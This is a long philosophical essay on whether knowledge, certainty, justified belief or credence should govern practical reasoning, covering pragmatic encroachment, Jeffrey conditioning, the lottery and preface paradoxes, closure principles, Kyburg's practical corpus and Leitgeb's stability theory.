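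Hawthorne and Stanley accept Fantl and McGrath's principle but object that their approach reverses the order of explanation. On that approach, the irrationality of waiting explains why DeRose doesn't know that the bank will be open. Intuitively, waiting would be irrational because he doesn't know. Hawthorne and Stanley get this intuitive order by giving known facts probability 1, so that his lack of knowledge explains why waiting is a bad risk.

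This still doesn't explain why he lacks the knowledge, since his evidence is as good as it was in the low-stakes case. With the invented costs above, waiting becomes worse than queueing once he would lose more than 81 if the bank were closed. If he stops knowing at exactly that point, the obvious explanation is that queueing then has the higher expected utility, given a probability of 0.95. But then the irrationality of waiting explains his lack of knowledge after all.

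Weatherson offers a partial answer to the worry that a bet can create or destroy knowledge. If a giant asteroid had hit Sarajevo on 27 June 1914, the First World War wouldn't have started when it did, but the absence of an asteroid doesn't help explain why it started. Similarly, Barry's belief is knowledge because it is true and rational. The absence of a dreadful bet isn't part of the explanation, even though he wouldn't have known if the genie had offered him one. So withdrawing the offer removes an obstacle to knowledge but doesn't create knowledge. On this view, though, the offer still explains why Barry doesn't know while it stands, which critics find hard to believe.

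### Keeping the knowledge and raising the standard

On Brown's own view, DeRose knows in both cases that the bank will be open, but he needs to be in a stronger position to rely on this when the stakes are high. Two people can know the same thing from stronger or weaker positions. Suppose one person knows from the newspaper that a film starts at seven, and another has read the same listing and also phoned the cinema. Both know when the film starts, but only the second can rule out a change to the programme since the paper was printed. In the high-stakes case, DeRose should rely on the bank being open only if he can rule out a change in its hours. If he told his wife "I know that it's open", he would imply that he can rule this out, so the claim sounds wrong even though it is true.

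The idea that acting requires more evidence when the stakes are higher is old. Weatherson finds it in Philo of Larissa, the last sceptical head of Plato's Academy, who didn't think anyone knew anything but still wanted to explain how people could act rationally.

The standard can also be lower than knowledge. In another of Brown's examples, a woman checks the train website and finds an express listed at 12.20. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. She doesn't know that there is an express at 12.20, but relying on it seems appropriate.

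Unlike defenders of the knowledge norm, Brown therefore holds that "you didn't know" can be a good criticism in many situations without knowledge being the standard in all of them. Similarly, "she is training for a marathon" can be a good justification for giving Alison the biggest portion of stew, even though training for a marathon is neither necessary nor sufficient for deserving it, since somebody else might be pregnant or starving.

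A critic could object that any higher standard will also have counterexamples, since even someone who knows that she knows *p* shouldn't accept every bet on it. Brown agrees and concludes that no single standard is sufficient for every choice.

Weatherson argues that views on which people keep their knowledge when the stakes are high lead to strange conversations. Suppose someone declines a terrible bet on the date of Agincourt. She says 1415 if we ask when the battle took place, but says it might not have been in 1415 if we ask why she declined. She is then committed to saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds incoherent. On Brown's account, she shouldn't give the first answer without qualification, because it implies that she can rule out more than she can, just as "I know" would. Weatherson finds this unattractive, since it is unclear what the point of knowledge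 is if people who know something aren't entitled to say it.

Anisa's game makes it harder to say what the stronger position is. Suppose she shouldn't choose the blue sentence because she needs more than ordinary knowledge that it will win. Weatherson points out that she has only ordinary knowledge of the rules too, since she learned them from someone else and game shows sometimes fail to pay out. So she doesn't meet the higher standard for believing that the red sentence will win either, and the standard can't explain why she should choose it. A natural reply is that doubts about the rules affect both sentences equally, while doubts about the battle affect only the blue one. But this reply relies only on comparing probabilities, which Weatherson separately argues isn't enough.

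In the deletion case, both encroachment and Brown's view imply that the agent should check the backup when the possible loss is 1,000. But on Brown's view, the agent can truthfully report that it knows the backup is complete even before it checks, although this doesn't settle whether it may delete the dataset. On the encroachment view, the same report may be true in a routine status update and false once the agent is considering the deletion.

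## Certainty, justified belief or credence as the standard instead

Brown concludes that no single standard is enough for every choice. Other critics of the knowledge norm still want one rule. Some require certainty, which is more demanding than knowledge, while others require only a justified belief, which may be false. Many Bayesians think that an agent doesn't need premises of this kind and should decide by its credences.

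### Relying only on what is certain

In *Certainty in Action*, Beddor proposes that when a decision depends on *p*, an agent may rely on *p* (take it as given) if and only if *p* is epistemically certain for that agent. An agent is *psychologically* certain of *p* if it has the highest possible degree of confidence in *p*, even if that confidence is irrational or *p* is false. A proposition is *epistemically* certain for an agent if the agent's epistemic position makes that degree of confidence in it permissible.

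Beddor's argument starts from what relying on something involves:

1. A person who reasons from the premise that the shop is open is doing something different from a person who reasons from the premise that it is 99.99 per cent likely to be open.
2. Anyone who has any doubt about whether the shop is open while she reasons is using the probabilistic premise. So relying on *p* requires psychological certainty of *p*.
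3. So she may rely on *p* only if she may be psychologically certain of it, which means only if *p* is epistemically certain for her.

To get the "if" half of his rule, Beddor also assumes that nothing else restricts what an agent may rely on. The second step is easier to dispute, since people seem able to set a doubt aside temporarily while still having it. Gao (2016), in *Belief, Knowledge and Action*, argues that people sometimes properly rely on propositions they don't even believe. Beddor would reply that such people rely on a related proposition they are certain of, for example that a theory is approximately true.

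The rule and the knowledge norm differ in a case by Baron Reed. Hugo knows a lot about Roman history, and a researcher asks him whether Caesar was born in 100 BC. A correct answer earns him a jellybean, a wrong one earns him a painful shock, and he may stay silent. He knows the answer but isn't absolutely certain of it, and it seems that he should stay silent. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment say that he doesn't know the answer when a shock is at stake. But Hugo could sensibly explain afterwards that he knew the answer, wasn't absolutely sure, and didn't want a shock. It would be much odder for him to say that he was rationally certain but didn't want to risk it.

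High stakes can't explain a second case, which Beddor adapts from Blake Roeber. A survey asks people to pick one true sentence from each of 100 pairs, and anyone who gets half of them right wins a keychain. One pair is "Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*". Someone who knows that Boethius wrote the book should still pick the second sentence, because it can't be false. This resembles Anisa's quiz about Agincourt, where Weatherson concluded that the player loses her knowledge. Beddor finds it implausible that a person taking the survey stops knowing who wrote the book as soon as she reads the other sentence, and he thinks she loses only her certainty.

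He explains both cases by how the word "certain" works. Like "flat" or "straight", it applies only to things that have the quality to the highest degree, but the purpose at hand determines which flaws count. An antenna that is straight enough for a television may not be straight enough for a satellite. Similarly, the threat of a shock makes small doubts about Caesar count. In the survey, comparison has the same effect, because anyone who asks which sentence is more certain will notice the slight difference between them. "Know" doesn't come in degrees, as we don't say that someone "very" knows something. "Knows for certain" also adds something to "knows", and a nervous examinee whose answers are always right seems to know them without being certain.

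Beddor also uses his rule against views like Brown's, on which the required standard varies with the situation. He asks what determines the standard. If only the stakes do, the survey results are left unexplained. Another answer is that an agent may rely on *p* whenever being in a better epistemic position on *p* wouldn't change what it should do. But suppose Mindy has a credence of 0.01 that it will snow, and someone offers her a bet that pays a million dollars if it snows and costs her a penny if it doesn't. She should accept the bet whether she has that credence or is sure of snow, so this answer lets her rely on the premise that it will snow. That is clearly wrong, because her reason for accepting is the one per cent chance of snow.

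### Whether certainty leaves any premises

An agent with a credence of 0.999 in *p* has less than the highest possible confidence in it. So on a strict reading of Beddor's rule, the agent in the deletion case can't rely on the backup being complete, and hardly anyone can rely on an ordinary fact. Unger drew a similar conclusion about certainty. If something is certain only when nothing could be more certain, perhaps only logical truths and one's own existence qualify.

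Beddor answers that the same reasoning would show that no pavement is flat, since a desk is flatter. Following David Lewis, he thinks the comparison changes the standard. Remote possibilities of error don't matter in an ordinary context, just as tiny bumps don't matter in an ordinary conversation about pavements. "It is certain that *p*" is true in a context if *p* holds in every possibility that is compatible with the agent's epistemic position and relevant in that context. Beddor suggests a parallel account of psychological certainty. On that account, an agent with a credence of 0.999 can still count as certain, as long as the remaining 0.001 consists of possibilities that aren't relevant to its decision.

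If the agent considers that the backup might have failed, that possibility usually becomes relevant, and the agent may no longer rely on the backup being complete. It can still use the premise that the backup is very likely complete, which often leads to the same action. In the deletion case, this premise gives the same results as the expected-utility calculation, so the agent checks first only when the possible loss is large.

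Beddor's rule leaves agents plenty of premises, but some of them are probabilities, and it can be hard to be certain of these. Elvis can't tell a 0.4 chance of rain from a 0.39 chance, so he neither knows nor is certain that rain is likely enough to justify buying the umbrella. Beddor suggests that credences themselves might count as certain if they meet conditions such as safety, but Elvis's credence isn't safe.

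It also matters what makes a possibility relevant. Beddor considers explaining the effect of high stakes through attention, since people who recognise that a mistake would be costly tend to think about how they could be wrong. This explanation is simple, but it would hold a careless doctor who never thinks about contamination to a lower standard than one who worries about it. Beddor's alternatives are to let the stakes raise the standard directly, or to require certainty strong enough for the choice at hand. The second avoids the problem with the doctor, but it needs an expected-utility calculation that includes the doubt to determine when an agent may ignore that doubt.

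### Justified belief and the deceived agent

Beddor thinks that certainty implies knowledge, so nobody can be epistemically certain of something false. Anyone who reasons from a false belief therefore breaks his rule as well as the knowledge norm, however good their grounds. Supporters of the justified belief standard think this verdict is mistaken.

They need more than ordinary justified belief, though. It makes sense to say "I believe the flight leaves from Terminal A, but we should check", and the belief may be perfectly justified. So they add something:

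- Ram Neta's rule, as Littlejohn (2009), in *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action*, states it, is that when a choice depends on *p*, an agent may treat *p* as a reason if and only if it justifiably believes that it *knows* *p*.
- Mikkel Gerken's rule, which Vollet (2018), in *The Warrant Account and the Prominence of 'Know'*, quotes, requires a belief with enough warrant for the situation. How much is enough depends on the stakes, the urgency, the available evidence and options, and the agent's social role. A false belief can have this warrant.
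- Fantl and McGrath require the justification that knowledge would need. According to a review of their book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, they argue that a belief can keep the warrant that knowledge provides even if it is false or true by luck.

In an example from Neta, aliens have replaced most of the people in a town with emotionless copies, but not one man's wife, who loves him. He knows that he should spend the money in his pocket on flowers if she loves him and on beer if she doesn't, and he buys flowers. He could easily have been living with a copy, so he arguably doesn't know that she loves him, but it is hard to see anything wrong with his reasoning. The same seems true of people whose beliefs are false through no fault of their own. If a scientist secretly removed Dave's brain last night and connected it to a machine that gives him normal experiences, his belief that he has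 hands is now false, but he reasons from it just as well as he did yesterday.

Defenders of the knowledge norm reply, as they do about the nurses, that such people have an excuse. DeRose, writing about assertion, says a person is excused only if she reasonably believes that she is following the norm. Gerken objects that a small child who reaches for a realistic fake apple has done nothing wrong, but may be too young to have beliefs about what she knows. If so, she can't meet DeRose's condition, and calling her excused looks like a move made only to save the norm. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* discusses a weaker condition, on which the child only needs good grounds for thinking that she knows, even if she never thinks it. But an excuse is supposed to give her credit for something she did, and merely having good grounds does not earn her that credit.

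Williamson has a better account of excuses. He thinks that a norm usually gives rise to two others. If people ought to keep their promises, they also ought to be disposed to keep them, and they ought to do what someone with that disposition would do. A person who breaks the original norm has an excuse if she does what someone disposed to follow it would have done in her situation, and a better excuse if she also has that disposition. On this account, the child in Gerken's case has an excuse even without having any thoughts about knowledge, because a child who normally reaches only for apples she knows to be there would have reached for this one too.

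Dave may still seem to deserve more than an excuse, since he has done everything right from his own point of view. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* accepts this and proposes that epistemic excuses are a positive achievement, because people earn them by exercising cognitive abilities. That is plausible, but an excuse that requires a person to think well looks a lot like what others call justification. In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra challenges an argument for distinguishing the two. Williamson argues that doing what a norm-abiding person would do can't amount to justification, because some people seem to meet this condition and still have unjustified beliefs. Dykstra replies that they don't meet the condition once we state it carefully, so Williamson needs another argument.

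Littlejohn offers a more direct argument against Neta's rule. Suppose a woman ought to leave, because staying will cause twice as much trouble as leaving. She has excellent but misleading evidence that she ought to stay, and justifiably believes that she knows this. Neta's rule then permits her to treat "I ought to stay" as a reason for, say, putting her foot in front of the closing door. Littlejohn finds it absurd that she is permitted to reason from this premise when she isn't permitted to stay. His opponents could avoid the problem by saying that false beliefs are never justified, but then they could no longer use Dave's case, which made justified belief attractive as the standard.

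They can also reply that "ought" may depend on a person's evidence. For example, the rescuer at the flooded mine ought to block neither shaft, although blocking the right one would save everybody. If the woman's evidence favours staying, perhaps she ought to stay and her belief is true. This reply handles most such cases, but not all, because people can also be wrong about what their evidence favours.

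Anyone who prefers justified belief also has to explain why people say "you didn't know" so readily. Gerken explains this by saying that in normal cases the warrant needed for knowledge is often necessary for action and nearly always sufficient, so asking about knowledge is a useful shortcut. Vollet uses one of Gerken's own cases to cast doubt on the claim that it is often necessary. A fan turns on the television because she believes that the match has started, based on a vague memory of what a tipsy stranger told her in a bar. Gerken thinks that her weak warrant is enough because so little is at stake. If so, weak warrant is probably enough for many everyday decisions, and asking about knowledge would often give the wrong answer. Gerken could say instead that the fan relies only on the possibility that the match has started, much as the walker with the umbrella relies on the chance of rain.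 That would protect the shortcut, but he could no longer use the case to show that weak warrant is enough for relying on a belief.

### Deciding by credence alone

According to the Bayesian rule, as stated in Simion's *No Epistemic Norm for Action* (2018), an act is rational only if it maximises expected utility by the agent's own credences and utilities. Every possibility with some credence stays in the decision table, so the agent doesn't need to take anything contingent as given. The rule departs from the knowledge norm whenever someone knows a fact but a small doubt about it changes which act is best. Hugo should stay silent because a jellybean isn't worth even a slight risk of a painful shock, and we don't need to decide whether he knows, is certain or has enough warrant.

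Simion gives this approach some indirect support. She notes that a rule can be about knowledge without being an epistemic rule. "Don't jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" is prudential advice because its purpose is to keep people alive, just as "drive slowly, because your sister gets carsick" is a moral demand and not a traffic law. She argues that most actions, such as eating breakfast, don't aim at knowledge or true belief, so prudence and morality determine how much evidence they need. A Bayesian would add that the amount can be worked out from expected utility. But Simion allows that practical *reasoning* may have an epistemic norm, since one of its purposes is to find out what one ought to do. Her argument therefore leaves open whether people may reason from premises they don't know to be true.

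Weatherson objects that a complete decision table needs a "none of the above" column, and that the Super Bowl planner has no usable probability for that column. The margin of error on the probability of a cancelled season, or of a win by a new team, is larger than the probability itself.

A Bayesian might say that the full table describes what makes her choice rational and that she doesn't have to fill it in. Weatherson distinguishes these two uses of a table. But if no number is correct for that column, the table can't describe what makes her choice rational either. A more promising reply is that she often needs only a rough limit. Suppose the column has a probability of at most 0.001 and the party's value in it is between −100 and 100. Then the column can add or subtract at most 0.1, which won't matter if the party is better than the alternative by 5. The theories of ambiguity that Rich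 discusses can use limits like these too.

The reply fails when she can't limit how bad things could get. But leaving the possibility out would also be strange then, because that has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Weatherson would let her leave it out only if she knew it wouldn't happen. So the difficulty of filling in the column doesn't by itself show that anyone may ignore the possibility.

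### Learning without becoming certain

Weatherson's other objection is about how credences change. The standard rule is conditionalisation. When an agent learns *E*, its new credence in any proposition *H* is its old credence in *H* on the assumption that *E* is true:

P_new(*H*) = P_old(*H* | *E*)

Since this gives the evidence itself a credence of 1, a Bayesian who updates this way does take some contingent propositions as given. Weatherson concludes that anyone who refuses to exclude any possibility has to refuse to treat anything contingent as evidence, and then owes us another account of how credences change. (The rule requires certainty of *E*, not knowledge, because an agent can give credence 1 to something false.)

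Richard Jeffrey provided such an account. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, says that conditionalisation is correct only if the agent now fully believes *E* and *E*'s relevance to every other proposition hasn't changed. His own rule drops the demand for full belief. If experience changes the agent's credence in *E* to *q*, then

P_new(*H*) = P_old(*H* | *E*) × *q* + P_old(*H* | not-*E*) × (1 − *q*)

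If *q* is 1, the second part disappears and the rule gives the same answer as conditionalisation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technician wants to know whether a backup is complete (*H*) and glimpses the drive's status light across a dim room. Let *E* be that the light is green. She thinks the backup is 0.99 likely to be complete if the light is green and 0.2 likely if it isn't. Before she looked, her credence in green was 0.5, so her credence in a complete backup was 0.595. The glimpse raises her credence in green to 0.9:

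P_new(*H*) = 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.911

If she had taken it as given that the light is green, her new credence would have been 0.99. With the costs from the deletion case, a careful check would be worthwhile only for a possible loss above 5. At a credence of 0.911, it is worthwhile for any loss above about 0.56. Jeffrey's rule therefore lets her learn from the glimpse without treating anything contingent as certain.

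Weatherson objects that he has never had an experience that taught him the exact probability of one proposition without teaching him some other proposition for certain. This seems to misdescribe the rule slightly, since the technician becomes 0.9 confident of green when she looks, rather than learning that its probability is 0.9. But the rule doesn't explain why 0.9 is a reasonable response. If the same glimpse had left her 0.7 confident, the same formula would have given 0.753.

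Philosophers call this the input problem. One constraint on a solution is that the order of two pieces of evidence shouldn't matter. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg apply this constraint to someone who reads newspaper columns by people whose opinions differ from hers, and show that it counts strongly against splitting the difference. If she starts with a credence of 0.4 and averages it first with a columnist's 0.8 and then with another's 0.2, she ends up at 0.4. If she reads them in the opposite order, she ends up at 0.55.

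Hartry Field's proposal avoids this by letting each experience multiply the odds by a fixed amount. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* describes Carl Wagner's result that, under weak assumptions, experiences must work this way if their order doesn't matter. The technician's glimpse multiplied the odds of green by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1. But then a second glimpse in the same dim light would raise them to 81:1, a credence of about 0.988, and a third would raise them further. That can't be right if she is just repeating the same look.

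Jeffrey's rule also doesn't determine which propositions the experience changes directly. Suppose the technician later learns that a lamp in the room casts green light on everything. She should become less confident that the status light is green. But before the glimpse, she thought the lamp's colour was unrelated to the status light's. When she applies the rule to "green" and "not green", her credences about the lamp given each of them stay the same, so the two remain unrelated. Learning about the lamp then leaves her credence in "green" at 0.9.

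Jonathan Weisberg presented this as a problem for Jeffrey's rule and for Bayesians generally. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg divides up the possibilities wrongly. If the status light isn't green but looked green, a green lamp is more likely than it was before, so the glimpse changes the credences that the rule keeps fixed. The technician should instead apply the rule to combinations of lamp and status light, so that she can revise her opinion later. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that the case is a problem for Jeffrey's rule. Wagner's answer seems correct, but the technician has to see that the lamp matters before she can divide the possibilities properly, and she can't learn that from the formula. The natural explanation of why her credence should be 0.9 is that she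 knows roughly how reliable her eyes are in poor light. A Bayesian who wants to do without knowledge can replace this with a further credence about the technician's eyesight, but that credence came from earlier experiences, and we can ask the same question about each of them.

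## Belief thresholds and plans with many premises

An agent that decides by credence alone keeps every doubt in its calculation. People rarely do this when they plan something complicated. Someone organising a wedding reasons from a long list of plain premises, such as that the hall is free on the day and that the caterer has the right address. The simplest way to get premises like these from credences is to round up, so that the agent believes any proposition it is confident enough of and may reason from whatever it believes. Rounding up one premise usually does little harm. But a wedding plan may have a hundred premises, and a small doubt about each can add up to a serious doubt about the plan.

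### Confidence above a threshold

Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* distinguishes a claim about what belief is from a claim about when belief is rational. On the threshold view, to believe a proposition is to have a credence of at least *t* in it. The Lockean thesis is that believing a proposition is rational exactly when a credence of at least *t* in it would be rational. Richard Foley proposed both claims in the early 1990s and named the thesis after some remarks of John Locke's. Philosophers place *t* between 0.5 and 1 but agree on little else about it, including whether it is the same in every context.

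Lotteries can help locate a person's threshold. If she believes that her ticket will lose when there are 100 tickets but suspends judgement when there are 50, her threshold is between 0.98 and 0.99. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) use puzzles about lotteries and books to describe how belief relates to confidence. (This is James Hawthorne, not the John Hawthorne who wrote with Stanley.) Silva counts both puzzles among the leading objections to the Lockean thesis.

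### The lottery and the preface

Let *t* be 0.99, and take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The lottery paradox runs as follows:

1. For each ticket, it is rational to have a credence of 0.999 that it will lose.
2. This is above *t*, so it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose.
3. If it is rational to believe each of several propositions, it is rational to believe their conjunction, the claim that all of them are true. So it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose.
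4. But it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, since everybody knows this.
5. It is never rational to believe a proposition and its negation at the same time.

Raising the threshold doesn't remove the contradiction, because for any *t* below 1, a lottery with more than 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) tickets produces it again. With a threshold of 0.9999, this happens once there are more than 10,000 tickets.

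A natural response is that people shouldn't believe that a ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. That would fit the judgement that the man who sells his ticket for a cent doesn't know it will lose. This response is much harder to apply to the preface paradox, named after authors who warn in a preface that their book must contain mistakes. In Silva's version, a woman makes 1,000 independent statements about what she did last year, each from a distinct memory. Suppose that her credence in each is 0.995 (a figure added here). This is above *t*, so she should believe each statement. But the probability that all are true is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.0067. Her credence that the list contains a mistake is therefore about 0.993, so she should believe that too. By step 3, she should also believe that it contains none.

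Silva uses the two paradoxes against different halves of the Lockean thesis. If the ticket holder shouldn't believe that his ticket will lose, then high confidence isn't enough for rational belief. If the woman should believe everything on her list taken together, then high confidence isn't necessary either, because she would rationally believe something she considers almost certainly false.

Rejecting step 3 blocks both contradictions, but the threshold view still has a problem with merely statistical evidence. The jurors in the prison case can be 0.99 confident that a prisoner picked at random attacked the guard, and many people think the jurors shouldn't believe outright that he did. Silva notes that rejecting step 3 doesn't solve this problem. The threshold view needs either a further condition on the kind of evidence an agent has or a threshold of 1.

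### How doubts add up

The counterpart of step 3 for knowledge is closure. *Single Premise Deduction and Risk* (Lasonen-Aarnio 2008) defines multi-premise closure as the principle that if someone knows each of several premises, comes to believe a conclusion solely by competently deducing it from them, and knows the premises throughout, then she knows the conclusion. Single-premise closure is the same principle for deductions from one premise.

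Probability treats the two principles differently. If *P* entails *Q*, then *Q* is at least as probable as *P*. But a conclusion from several premises can be less probable than any of them. When the premises are independent, we multiply their probabilities to find the probability that all of them are true:

| Credence in each premise | 10 premises | 100 premises | 1,000 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
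| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a wedding plan depends on 100 independent premises, each with a credence of 0.99, at least one of them is probably false. The planner can still be confident that nearly all of them are true, but that is enough only if the plan would work even with one or two false premises.

Real premises are often connected. A hundred premises at 0.99 could be either all true or all false, perhaps because they come from the same spreadsheet, and then the probability that all are true is 0.99. They could also be like the claims that each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery will lose. If exactly one ticket wins, the probability that all those claims are true is 0. However the premises are connected, the probability that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities of being false.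 So with 100 premises at 0.999, the probability that all are true is at least 0.9.

Lasonen-Aarnio turns this arithmetic into an argument about knowledge. People know many independent facts that have a slight chance of being false. For example, someone can know that a pen will land on the table when she drops it, even if physics leaves a tiny chance that it will pass straight through. Someone who is right by luck doesn't have knowledge, and anyone who is right about a proposition with a high chance of being false is right by luck. A long enough conjunction of such facts has a high chance of being false, so nobody can know it, and multi-premise closure fails.

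Someone who gives up the step from separate premises to their conjunction also has to restrict ordinary "if–then" reasoning. From *p* alone, she can deduce "if *q*, then both *p* and *q*". If she also knows *q*, unrestricted "if–then" reasoning takes her to "both *p* and *q*".

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that even single-premise closure isn't safe, because competent reasoners sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a premise has a 0.99 chance of being true and the reasoner deduces correctly 99 per cent of the time. The chance that the premise is true and the deduction is correct is only about 0.98, which may be too low for knowledge if 0.99 was barely enough. She concludes that we have to reject both closure principles or revise both.

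A conclusion correctly deduced from one premise is at least as probable as the premise, but a conjunction of 100 doubtful premises can be improbable even if the reasoner makes no mistakes. The risk of a mistake in the deduction is a reason to doubt the reasoner, not the conclusion itself. However, someone who can't tell whether she has made a mistake has to allow for both that risk and the uncertainty of her premises.

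### Two laws and one choice

Long plans aren't necessary to cause trouble. Hawthorne and Stanley devised a case with only two premises. A woman can do A or B. If law *x* is in force, doing A will cost her a fine of 10, and if law *y* is in force, it will cost her another fine of 10. Doing B carries no risk of a fine. Her credence is 0.9 that *x* is in force, 0.9 that *y* is, and 0.8 that both are. To complete the case, suppose that A is worth 19 before any fines and that B is worth 0:

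| Laws in force | Probability | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Only *x* | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Only *y* | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |

(These probabilities add up to 1, so she is sure that at least one law is in force.) The value of A depends on what she takes as given:

- Nothing: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = 1, so she should do A.
- Law *x*: the probability of *y* is now 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, so A is worth 19 − 10 − 8.89, or about 0.11, and she should still do A. The same is true if she takes only *y* as given.
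- Both laws: A is worth −1, so she should do B.

She can safely take either law as given, but not both, so each law passes Fantl and McGrath's matching-preferences test and the conjunction fails it. If a credence of 0.8 is enough for belief and nothing else prevents her from knowing, the test suggests that she knows *x* is in force and knows *y* is in force, but doesn't know that both are, even after she deduces it. Hawthorne and Stanley conclude that anyone who values multi-premise closure should be wary of Fantl and McGrath's framework. They also warn that giving up closure may have far-reaching consequences that philosophers haven't properly appreciated.

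Taking things as given is often reckless, but if she takes both laws as given, she is too cautious. She turns down an option with an expected value of 1 because she ignores the chance of escaping one of the fines.

She could test each new premise against those she has already taken as given, but then which law she may treat as settled would depend on which she happened to think of first, even though her evidence for both is equally good. If she starts with *x*, then *y* fails the test, because adding it changes her choice from A to B. Rejecting *y* gives the right answer, but if she starts with *y*, then *x* fails instead.

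### Kyburg's practical corpus

Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, accepts that agents need plain premises and denies that they may combine them freely. Kyburg (2013), in *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, describes two stocks of statements. The evidential corpus holds the agent's evidence, such as measurements. The practical corpus holds the statements it takes for granted when it decides. A statement enters the practical corpus only if its probability given the evidential corpus is above a threshold *p*. (Kyburg uses ranges of probability instead of exact figures, so strictly the bottom of the range must be above *p*.)

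The stakes determine the threshold *p*. Suppose Sam and Sally are going to bet on something, and each has $100 and no change. The most lopsided bet they can make is $99 against $1, so a probability above 0.99 or below 0.01 can't guide their betting. In that setting, anything with a probability above 0.99 counts as practically certain.

We can apply the same idea to the deletion case. When the possible loss is 10, deleting at once is better than checking first by 0.05 if the backup is complete and worse by 9.95 if it isn't. The odds are therefore 199 to 1 and the threshold is 0.995. The agent's credence of 0.999 is above this, so it may take it as given that the backup is complete. When the possible loss is 1,000, the odds are 19,999 to 1 and the threshold is 0.99995, so the agent must check. Expected utility gives the same answers, because in a choice this simple the threshold is the point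 at which the two options have equal expected utility. Kyburg's approach saves work only if the agent can set one threshold for a whole range of decisions.

Statements can also be removed from the practical corpus. If the evidence is that Tweety is a bird, the corpus includes "Tweety can fly", because practically all birds fly. If the agent then learns that Tweety is an ostrich, the negation replaces that statement. By contrast, conditionalising on further evidence can never lower a credence of 1.

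A conjunction enters the practical corpus only if its own probability meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, each of the two laws enters but their conjunction, at 0.8, doesn't, so the woman can't use it to argue against doing A. Kyburg thinks this matches how people reason, because to be confident of a complex argument's conclusion, they need a reason to accept all its premises together, as well as each one separately. He keeps single-premise closure, which means accepting anything that follows from one accepted statement, because the consequence is at least as probable as the statement.

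Kyburg doesn't require evidence to be certain either, because any measurement can be wrong. He wants any two pieces of evidence together to meet the practical corpus's threshold, *p*, so he suggests a threshold of √*p* for each piece. If *p* is 0.99, that is about 0.995. Three pieces together may fall below *p*.

This is the most sensible way of giving up closure, but it makes long plans laborious. The wedding planner has to check that every premise is in her practical corpus and also estimate how likely the premises are to be true together. She can do this by adding up her doubts about each one, even if she doesn't know how the premises are connected. For example, a credence of 0.9999 in each of 100 premises is enough for her to be at least 0.99 confident that they are all true.

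### Knowing an improbable conjunction

Anyone who wants to keep closure can give known facts probability 1, as in knowledge-based decision theory. If every premise has probability 1, so does the conjunction, however many premises it has. The two-laws case then can't arise in its original form, because a woman for whom each law has a probability of only 0.9 doesn't know that either is in force. If she knew that both were in force, she should do B.

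In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) rejects the choice between scepticism and giving up multi-premise closure. On his view, whether a belief is safe depends on what could easily have happened, not on how probable the belief is. If a safe belief must be true in every nearby possibility, then the conjunction of 1,000 safe beliefs is also true in every nearby possibility, and no risk accumulates. Williamson accepts that in extreme cases people can know truths that are objectively improbable. Lasonen-Aarnio considers a looser requirement, on which a safe belief has to be true only in most nearby possibilities, so the small risks add up again.

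Many people will find it hard to accept that someone can know an improbable conjunction. Silva takes twelve independent claims at 0.9, whose conjunction has a probability of about 0.28, and asks whether it could be rational to believe something that one can see is much more likely to be false. A defender of closure can reply that the principle applies only to someone who knows every premise. The woman with 1,000 memories should expect five of them to be false. If even one is false, she doesn't know every premise, so closure doesn't imply that she knows the whole list.

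That reply protects the principle but makes it almost useless for planning, because she will rarely know everything on her list and probably can't tell when she does. And if known facts have probability 1, then whenever she does know everything on the list, she should stake her life on all of it for a dollar, which is even harder to believe than the Wednesday bet.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

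In *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both closure and a threshold below 1. In his theory, high credence is enough for belief only if it is also stable. In the theory's basic form, a proposition is stable if the agent's credence in it would stay above a half on learning anything compatible with it. The agent's strongest belief has to be a stable proposition, and the agent believes whatever follows from it.

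When there are finitely many possibilities, stability is easy to test. A proposition with a credence below 1 is stable if each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false combined. The worst news for the proposition would be that either its least likely possibility is the actual one or the proposition is false. A proposition that passes the test would still be more likely than not given that news.

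Suppose a man has lost his umbrella. His credence is 0.6 that it is in the hall, 0.25 that it is at the office and 0.15 that it is on the train.

- "Hall" is stable, because 0.6 is more than 0.25 + 0.15.
- "Hall or office" is stable, because even the less likely of its two possibilities, at 0.25, is more probable than the train.
- "Hall or train" isn't stable, because the train is less probable than the office.

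So he may believe that the umbrella is in the hall, which amounts to a threshold of 0.6, or more cautiously believe only that it isn't on the train, which amounts to a threshold of 0.85. Both thresholds preserve closure, but a threshold of 0.75 wouldn't. He would then believe "hall or office" (0.85) and "hall or train" (0.75), which together entail that the umbrella is in the hall, but he wouldn't believe that, because his credence in it is only 0.6. On Leitgeb's theory, which thresholds an agent can choose depends on how its credence is spread over the possibilities.

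In the 1,000-ticket lottery, every ticket is equally likely to win, so no proposition that rules out a ticket is stable. The holder can't believe that his ticket will lose, so the paradox doesn't arise. The result is much worse for the woman with 1,000 memories. If she considers every combination of true and false statements, the strongest thing she may believe about her list is that at least one statement on it is true. Nothing stronger is stable, because the combinations it rules out are always more probable together than some combination it allows. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and this example suggests why.

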